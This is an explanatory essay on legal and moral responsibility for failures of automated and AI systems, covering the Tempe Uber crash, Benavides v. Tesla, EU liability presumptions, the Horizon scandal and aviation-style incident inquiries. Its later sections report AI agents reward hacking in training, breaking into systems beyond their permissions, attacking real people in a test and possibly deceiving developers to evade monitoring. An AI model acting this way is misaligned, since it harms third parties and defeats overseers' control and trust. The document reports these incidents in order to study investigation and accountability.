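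Certification can add to the problem. Elish points out that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certifiers examine the autopilot as software, not how it works with a surprised pilot. If the handover goes wrong, officially only the pilot has failed.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Apart from patients' complaints of pain, the technicians had no sign that anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiry. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident. Another difference from the Therac-25 case is that the operators in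 her two main examples had at least some sign that the system was malfunctioning.

### The Tempe prosecution

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe while its operator was looking down. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the operator. In 2019, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

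Uber settled with the victim's family out of court without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call this a missed opportunity to test questions of civil liability for AI. They note that companies may settle partly to avoid setting a precedent and to keep a court from examining how they work.

The outcome only partly fits Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone, which is about people who had limited control. Porter and colleagues point out that the operator alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures, but they accept that she was negligent. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, watching the road was her job, and federal investigators thought an attentive operator could have started to respond in time. The label would fit better if she had been watching the road and reacted half a second too late.

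The operator's duty was clear, but she may not have been able to fulfil it. Uber had left her to watch alone for rare failures, and it seldom checked whether its operators were paying attention. The company also had a duty to design a job that people could do safely.

Uber's failure does not cancel the operator's, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Voters in a close election likewise have degrees of responsibility that need not add up to one. In the Tempe case, the lack of any court examination of Uber's part in the death is a stronger ground for complaint than the operator's conviction.

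The problem of many hands may help explain this difference. Criminal liability usually requires a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, which are easier to establish for one person on camera than for a company whose safety decisions were spread across many employees. The federal accident report named none of the people behind Uber's inadequate risk assessment. Ryan and colleagues also cite research that found the company was under pressure to deliver results and staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. An individual engineer might therefore have had a reasonable explanation for the poor assessment, even if Uber as a whole did not.

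### Mapping responsibilities before a failure

The same group at the University of York has developed a way to look for such problems in advance. The method, which Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, applied to the Tempe crash and to a medical tool, has four main steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the people, institutions and AI systems involved, with their tasks and duties, the resources they use and who is subordinate to whom.
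2. Consider how each task or resource could fail, with the help of guidewords such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient". Check whether any duty is unassigned, duplicated or not communicated.
3. Draw a second diagram that shows what each responsibility would become after such a failure. A person's task may turn into moral answerability or legal liability, but an AI system can only be a cause.
4. Add tasks that would reduce the risk, and give them to whoever is best able to carry them out.

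In the Tempe diagram, for example, the driving system had the task of warning about a collision but gave the warning "late", and it is only causally responsible for the delay. The operator is answerable for intervening too late, and Uber for its insufficient risk assessment.

The medical tool predicts whether people with type 2 diabetes will develop complications. The researchers had about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15 per cent of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5 per cent for the other, so the tool might make more mistakes about more deprived patients. Clinic staff kept the records to treat patients, so no one had been responsible for collecting data to train an AI system. The team therefore added the task of compensating for this bias and gave it to the developer.

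Missing data was also a problem in the triage example, where the integrator's code replaced a missing blood pressure with a normal one and a man with sepsis waited two hours. The table below shows what the method might produce for that case.

| Duty | Who has it | Do they have the control? | Do they have the information? | Guideword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what inputs the tool needs | Developer | Yes | Partly; it may not know how others fill in missing values | Not communicated |
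| Handle missing values safely | Integrator | Yes, it writes the code | No, unless it asks clinicians how ill such patients tend to be | Incorrect |
| Decide which scores mean waiting | Hospital | Yes, within the limits of its staffing | No, unless it asks how the tool treats missing values | Insufficient |
| Notice when a score is wrong | Nurse | Little, with eleven other people waiting | No, the screen shows a 4 but not the substituted value | Insufficient |
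| Store the inputs behind each score | Nobody | – | – | Unassigned |

The nurse is responsible for catching everyone else's mistakes but lacks the time and information to do it. The nurse may have known that nobody had taken the man's blood pressure, but not that the software would treat the missing reading as normal. Under the conditions Porter and colleagues set out, the nurse was a cause of the wait and can reasonably be asked about it, but blaming the nurse for a danger they could not reasonably have foreseen would be hard to justify. The integrator and the hospital also lacked information, but they could have obtained it by asking before anyone used the tool, so their ignorance is a weaker excuse.

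The table also helps in choosing a remedy. Marking the substituted value on the screen would give the nurse the information but not the time to act on it. The hospital could order nurses to measure every missing blood pressure, but on a busy night this might be another duty they could not fulfil. It would be better for the integrator to change the code so that the tool cannot give a 4 or a 5 until someone has entered a real measurement. The hospital would still need enough staff to take the measurements, but a patient's safety would no longer depend on a tired nurse suspecting that the score was wrong.

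The York team had not yet run a formal study of the method with safety engineers in industry or tried it on a real system's safety case, and a diagram can include only the failures that somebody thinks of. A hospital could also misuse the method by writing down that the nurse is responsible for catching errors, which would create a moral crumple zone in advance. To prevent this, Cockburn says that a map of responsibilities has to match who is technically able to change what. He would also ask whether the person overseeing a system could change the outcome competently, reliably and with authority.

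Organisations also have to follow the standards that exist. Safety standards in England's National Health Service already require a clear division of accountability for digital tools, but Cockburn cites research that found only 25.6 per cent of the tools in use were fully assured.

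## How the law assigns liability when the cause is hard to prove

If the man with sepsis sues over the two hours he spent in the waiting room, he could bring two main kinds of claim. In a fault liability claim, usually for negligence, he must prove that someone breached a duty of care and that the breach caused him damage. In a product liability claim, he must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused him damage. Lawyers call this strict liability because he doesn't usually have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

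The patient's medical records will prove the damage. To prove a breach or a defect, he has to find out that the integrator's code filled in a normal blood pressure. To prove causation, he has to show that a real measurement would have changed the score, but the hospital kept no record of the inputs. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. By that standard, a 90 per cent chance that a missing reminder changed Claude Mythos 5's next step would be enough, but a 40 per cent chance would not. Someone without access to the network or its inputs can't calculate such a figure.

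He would also need to pay an expert. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in January that a federal judge in New York had dismissed a claim that a faulty Tesla touchscreen caused a crash. The driver had offered no expert testimony, which the court required for claims about complex software and vehicle controls.

Claimants bear the burden of proof because it would be unfair to make people pay whenever they cannot prove their innocence. *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* (Law360) reports that a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist because the jury had been told it could infer negligence unless he disproved it. Florida can be stricter with manufacturers. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) describes an appeals court upholding a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded.

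### The European Union's presumptions

The most thorough attempt to help claimants is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It counts software as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The claimant must still prove defect, damage and causation, but in five situations the court presumes one or more of these. The examples below assume that the man is suing the integrator.

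| What the court finds | What it presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The integrator withholds its code |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The tool breaks a medical-device rule |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | The tool freezes and nobody gets a score |
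| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | The tool underrates urgent patients, and one waits too long |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody stored the inputs, but the code usually fills in a normal reading |

The last situation matters most for neural networks, because a wrong score of 4 looks the same as a correct one. How much the presumption helps a claimant depends largely on what "likely" means. German courts normally require a judge to be convinced of a fact, so a presumption based on likelihood makes a claim considerably easier to prove. Irish courts already require only that a fact be more likely than not, so the presumption adds little unless "likely" means something weaker.

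Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 European Court of Justice ruling that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. This reasoning suits software well because every copy of a frozen network has the same weights. However, it helps more with proving a defect than with proving that the defect caused the harm, because a defective tool may still have scored a particular patient correctly.

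The directive also eases the problem of many hands. If the developer and the integrator are both liable, the man can claim the whole sum from either, and the hospital's mistakes do not reduce what they owe him. They can then argue over who should bear the cost.

Defendants can rebut every presumption. A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence could become important for neural networks that fail in ways nobody expected, although member states may remove it for some products. A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update caused the defect, or that the defect arose because it failed to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold,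 which answers part of Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap.

Member states must implement the directive in national law by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The new rules cover products first supplied after 8 December 2026, so a triage tool supplied in 2025 remains under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

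The new directive covers only death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software would therefore need another kind of claim, as would a patient who wants to sue the hospital over its night-time rule. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left fault-based claims to national law.

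### Deciding in advance who must answer

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving car will need a designated responsible party before anything goes wrong. This authorised self-driving entity, typically the car's manufacturer or software developer, must keep the car up to the required safety standard. The person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

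Compensation works differently, under an Act of 2018. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but does not have to find a defect in its software. The record of whether a person or a computer was driving is therefore crucial.

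Under a California law in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This blocks the argument that a responsibility gap leaves nobody liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else, and the claimant still has to prove the case.

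### *Benavides v. Tesla*

American courts have tested many of these issues in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system had limited the car's speed to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

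The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert but no explanation. McGee accepted that he was responsible for watching the road and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon, argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly and given inadequate warnings. The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In three months, the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. McGee had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again.

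Causation was hard to prove because it depended on what McGee would have done with a different car. One of the plaintiffs' experts admitted that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom still let the design and warning claims go to trial because the plaintiffs had enough evidence for a jury to find that, more likely than not, a defect had been a substantial factor in their injuries. They did not have to rule out the possibility that McGee would have been distracted by his phone anyway.

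The best record of the crash was missing for years. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" immediately after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot.

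In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker, who found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that its servers had held the data all along, although a member of its Autopilot team testified that somebody had probably deleted the central copy. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to repay the cost of recovering it.

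Both sides thought the recovered data helped them. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so a warning at that point would have given a distracted driver little time. If McGee had been looking, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds. This supports both Tesla's claim that an attentive driver could have stopped and the plaintiffs' claim that Tesla should have done more to keep McGee attentive, or kept Autopilot off that road.

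In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jury had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. McGee had settled separately. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer found liable for the same crash would owe Angulo full compensation, because a driver's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes a bystander.

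Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause, that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the argument about data had turned the jury against the company. One of the plaintiffs' experts had told the press she thought the punitive damages were a response to Tesla's handling of the data. The judge refused the request in February 2026.

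Tesla appealed. In July, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

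The plaintiffs could attack decisions that people at Tesla had made about where Autopilot would work and how it would respond to inattentive drivers, so the jury did not need a full explanation of the car's behaviour. The two sides even disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking. Claims about design decisions are easier to prove than a claim about why a network misread an image, and they often concern changes that could prevent more crashes.

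### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A presumption can also make it harder to challenge evidence from a faulty computer. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices of theft, false accounting and similar crimes. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, which showed money missing from the branches. Many of those convicted went to prison or lost their homes.

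Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed this rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster who said that Horizon was wrong had to point to a sign of error, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

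In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

The presumption itself has been slower to change. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it, and suggested exempting routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from any stricter rule. The presumption was still law when the call for evidence closed. Returning to the old rule across the board would burden thousands of cases in which nobody doubts the computer. A court could instead require proof of reliability whenever a case depends on disputed output from a specialised system,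 and make the party that controls the system disclose its known errors.

Horizon's presumption and the EU's are all rebuttable, but the EU's generally work against the party with better access to the evidence, whereas Horizon's worked against the party with less. A presumption like Horizon's could also work against the nurse in the triage case. If the integrator's code had filled in a normal blood pressure in the hospital's records, a court that presumed the computer was right might conclude that somebody had taken the reading.

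### Do presumptions discourage finding the cause?

If a court can award compensation without an explanation of the failure, the defendant may pay and never look for the cause, leaving the next patient in the same danger. A supplier might treat claims as a running cost, especially if an insurer pays them and finding the fault would be expensive.

The usual reply is that disclosure duties and the right of rebuttal reward companies that keep good records. For example, suppose a supplier faces ten claims, and its software caused the harm in four of them. Good records would show whether the software was the cause in each case, but without records nobody could prove it either way. Suppose also that each claimant has enough evidence to trigger a presumption where the law provides one.

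| Rule | Claims lost with good records | Claims lost without records |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant must prove the case | 4 | 0 |
| The court presumes a defect and causation unless the supplier rebuts them | 4 | 10 |

Under the ordinary rule, this supplier loses four more claims if it keeps good records, so it does better by keeping none. Under the presumption, good records let it defeat six claims it would otherwise lose. This is a strong argument for presumptions when the defendant decides what to record.

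The EU directive requires defendants to disclose only evidence they have, so a supplier that never logged the inputs does not breach this duty by failing to produce them. If a case is excessively difficult to prove, a court can still presume a defect or causal link, but only if the claimant shows that it is likely. Specific logging duties are therefore still useful, because breaking one could lead a court to presume a defect if the duty was meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The AI Act's logging duties cannot help claimants this way until they start to apply.

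Disclosure also depends on judges enforcing it. According to CleanTechnica (2025), a judge in another Florida case found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two disclosure orders from 2023. Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of testing material in July 2025. A claimant could struggle to use so much material even if it arrived on time, and the EU directive lets courts require evidence in an easily understandable form.

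The objection still has some force even when disclosure is perfect. A supplier can rebut a claim by showing that its tool would have given the same score with a real blood pressure, without learning why the network weighs its inputs as it does. A strong presumption may also encourage defendants to settle before anyone sees the evidence. The *Benavides* plaintiffs told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a large confidential settlement. If they had accepted, the public would probably have learned much less about the data.

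Courts can reasonably presume a defect in order to compensate someone. Refusing compensation until somebody finds the cause would be worse, because the company best able to find it would gain by not looking. But courts should not treat the presumption as a finding about what happened. An investigation with a different purpose may still have to establish what happened.

### Should a certificate protect its holder?

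A company that has met every requirement might reasonably ask what more it should have done. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, argues that unpredictable damages will make manufacturers abandon new safety features. It adds that automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane could make cars brake for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind. A jury sees the person a design failed to protect but not the people an alternative design might have hurt, while a regulator can consider both groups.

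This argument is strongest when a regulator has weighed the risks and benefits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. That process took the agency about 1,200 hours on average. In 1996 the Court had allowed claims over a device cleared by a faster route, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether the device was similar to one already on sale. Most medical devices that use AI in the United States take the faster route.

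Car manufacturers have a weaker case. American law lets them certify their own cars and states that meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt them from common-law liability. The standards that Tesla says it met or exceeded came largely from industry. The federal car-safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

Under the EU directive, a certificate gives a manufacturer little protection from liability. The manufacturer escapes liability if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, for example because the law required a dangerous part. Otherwise, compliance is one factor for the court to consider, and even full compliance creates no presumption that the product is safe. Breaking a mandatory safety rule, however, can create a presumption that the product is defective.

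That imbalance is justified as long as certifiers know little about how learned systems will behave in untested conditions. Broad immunity would also give suppliers a reason to ask for the narrowest test and to stop looking for problems once they passed it.

Compliance is a better reason to protect companies from punishment. According to Tesla's account of *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court held in 2025 that the company could not face punitive damages over another Autopilot crash because the car met industry and regulatory standards. Punitive damages in Florida require intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Honest compliance is evidence against both, but it is not a reason to leave an injured bystander uncompensated. A company should lose its protection from punitive damages if it misled the certifier or hid what it later learned, because the certifier never had a chance to examine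 those facts.

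## Who investigates, and why safety inquiries are kept apart from blame

A court can presume that a product was defective and award an injured person compensation, even if nobody ever learns why the product failed. In aviation, governments assign the search for causes to investigators who have no say in who should pay. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex.

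### How an aviation inquiry works

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, follows this model. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The department includes the FAA, which certifies aircraft, so investigators who worked there might have had to criticise their own employer. The Board makes recommendations but cannot write regulations or fine anyone. The department must respond to recommendations addressed to it but may refuse to follow them.

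The Board does have strong powers to collect evidence. It can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records, as Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI note in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The Board can also talk to employees and hire outside experts.

Investigators still need help from the people who built the aircraft. The Board therefore invites companies whose staff or products were involved to join the inquiry as "parties". They supply technical experts but may not send lawyers or insurers, and they need permission to publish what the inquiry finds. Parties help to establish the facts and can propose conclusions, but the Board does the analysis. In 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to an inquiry into a fatal Autopilot crash in California because the company had released information about the crash. Tesla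 said it had withdrawn by choice. Either way, the Board could continue the inquiry because it could still compel Tesla to hand over evidence.

US law also bars anyone from using the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports, so a jury can hear how fast an aircraft was flying but not what the Board thought caused the crash.

### Candour and accountability

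The main argument for this arrangement is that people will speak more freely if they are not punished for what they say. Suppose a mechanic misread a confusing instruction and left out a step. If admitting this could lead to a lawsuit or a prison sentence, the mechanic has good reason to keep quiet, and the next mechanic will have to work from the same confusing instruction.

In 2001 Denmark's parliament changed the law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of mistakes is very unlikely to have risen that much, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of them.

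Victims may find this hard to accept. They are owed an account of who did wrong, and an inquiry that does not give one can seem to protect the industry. They may also have to pay their own experts to argue for a conclusion that the Board has already published.

Different bodies can hold separate inquiries into the same event, but this doesn't fully separate safety findings from blame. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB looked for ways to prevent another one, while prosecutors decided whom to charge. Yet the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and most readers would take that as blame.

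A no-blame inquiry does not excuse everything. Under what safety specialists call a "just culture", an employer or regulator does not punish honest mistakes that are understandable given a person's training and experience, but does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. For example, American pilots can report their own errors to a confidential system that NASA runs. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not if the violation was a crime or caused an accident.

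People must still decide whether to speak before they know how a prosecutor will classify their mistake. Annex 13 protects witness statements and cockpit recordings, but a national authority can release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The case for leniency is also stronger for individuals than for companies. A tired controller may be the only person who knows what happened, but an investigator with legal powers can obtain a company's records without its consent.

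### When the developer investigates itself

Investigators of AI agents have mostly had no such powers. Usually the developer investigates its own system, which helps because it holds the model, the logs and the training data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged some of the behaviour behind the attack. During one training run, agents increasingly exploited weaknesses in their surroundings when their tools did not work, and sometimes received rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward.

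A developer also decides how thoroughly to search for incidents. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed a set of test runs that had been connected to the internet. Its staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and one contained the company's fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nothing suggests that the first search was dishonest, but preparing for an outside reader made the record more complete. Without an outside reader, the public depends on a company to volunteer bad news. Cruise's staff failed to do so when they met regulators after one of its cars had dragged a woman.

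### What METR could and could not examine

METR's inquiry at OpenAI was the first of its kind on this scale, and METR published the terms of the inquiry. The table compares them with the terms of an NTSB inquiry.

| | NTSB after an air crash | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The Board, under its legal mandate | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Questions | The Board chooses them | OpenAI and METR agreed on seven |
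| Events covered | Whatever the Board thinks relevant | 26 June to 13 July, dates set by OpenAI |
| Time | Usually one to two years | Six days on site |
| Evidence | The Board can compel it | OpenAI chose what to provide, partly at METR's request |
| Publication | The Board decides | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The dates excluded important events. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they kept breaking into the company's systems after 13 July. The seven questions also left out three topics that METR had earlier said such an investigation could cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies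 were also out of scope.

Within these limits, OpenAI was cooperative. METR's staff planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The number of transcripts they could read grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased others. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

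METR wrote in a footnote that it was aware its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. An investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful even if nobody applies pressure. An NTSB investigator has less reason to be, because Boeing cannot decline the next inquiry.

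METR (2025) describes an earlier review for OpenAI with narrow terms, in which a recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 working days. METR's agreement with Anthropic to review Anthropic's own incidents is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. As of late November, METR had not listed a report on those incidents among its publications.

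### When a government tester is involved

A government institute has no product to sell, but it may have contributed to the failure it is investigating. AISI ran the July test in which agents with open internet access and a faulty prompt attacked real people, so its investigation had to cover its own decisions.

Anthropic assessed the same incident separately. AISI would look better if the fault lay mainly with the model, and Anthropic would look better if it lay mainly with the test. Both accounts are more credible because AISI reported faults in its own test and Anthropic condemned its own model's behaviour. But neither organisation was independent, and in aviation the case would usually go to a third body that had no part in the test.

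Testers also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions the company now asks outside testers to accept when they use such models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Testers should normally block internet access, check that each task is solvable, tell the model what it must not touch, and monitor it closely enough to stop a run that goes wrong. These precautions are sensible, and several address the faults in AISI's test, but they are also terms that a company sets for the people who examine its products.

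### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who help an outside investigator take a risk if their employer can later decide they said too much. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

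OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by the three but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

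Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She says it had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

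Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. METR did publish further work from inside OpenAI on 22 October. A METR employee and a Redwood Research researcher had spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

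These statements do not establish which side is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and any company needs rules about confidential material. But if its staff do not know what Korbak did wrong, they cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same, and they may say less to the next investigator even if OpenAI's account is true.

Written permission like that in Anthropic's agreement would reduce the uncertainty. Current law helps less. California protects safety staff at frontier AI companies who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act, but this protection does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

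### Duties to report

Investigators also have to find out that a failure has happened. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for such a disruption. The provider must then investigate, so the company still conducts the first inquiry.

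Article 73 has had little practical effect because the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

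The definition of such an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would probably depend on how the deception rule is interpreted. Aviation rules, by contrast, cover serious incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as the Air Canada jet's near miss at San Francisco, because a similar incident could kill people.

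American officials have also started inquiries. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and IAPP reports that a senator planning a subcommittee investigation gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. These inquiries may establish whether OpenAI broke the law or misled the public, but they give its engineers little reason to volunteer their mistakes. In the United States, compulsory inquiries into AI agents may lead to blame, safety inquiries are voluntary, and no body can compel evidence solely to prevent the next failure.

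### Auditors, inspectors and a permanent board

Six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check against. The companies will also choose their own auditors. A House bill that Reuters (2026) described in July would instead have the Department of Commerce accredit the auditors who examine the security of the most powerful models.

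In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose a system modelled on financial auditing, with rules that a company clearly meets or fails. They acknowledge that financial audits have failed in cases of fraud such as Enron. Even an honest auditor mostly finds breaches of existing rules, while an accident investigator may discover that a rule is missing. Falco and colleagues, who include a former NTSB chairman, therefore also want trusted investigation agencies and a public store of anonymous data about accidents and near misses.

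In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability. Because the same minister appoints the inspectors and authorises the vehicles, the inspectors' independence will depend partly on how the minister's department separates the two jobs.

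Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate serious AI incidents in general. It could compel documents and testimony, and work with outside specialists such as METR. To protect developers, it would open a case only when clear triggers were met, keep to the incident in question and protect some confidential information. It would also have priority over other agencies, so that a company would not face several investigations of the same facts.

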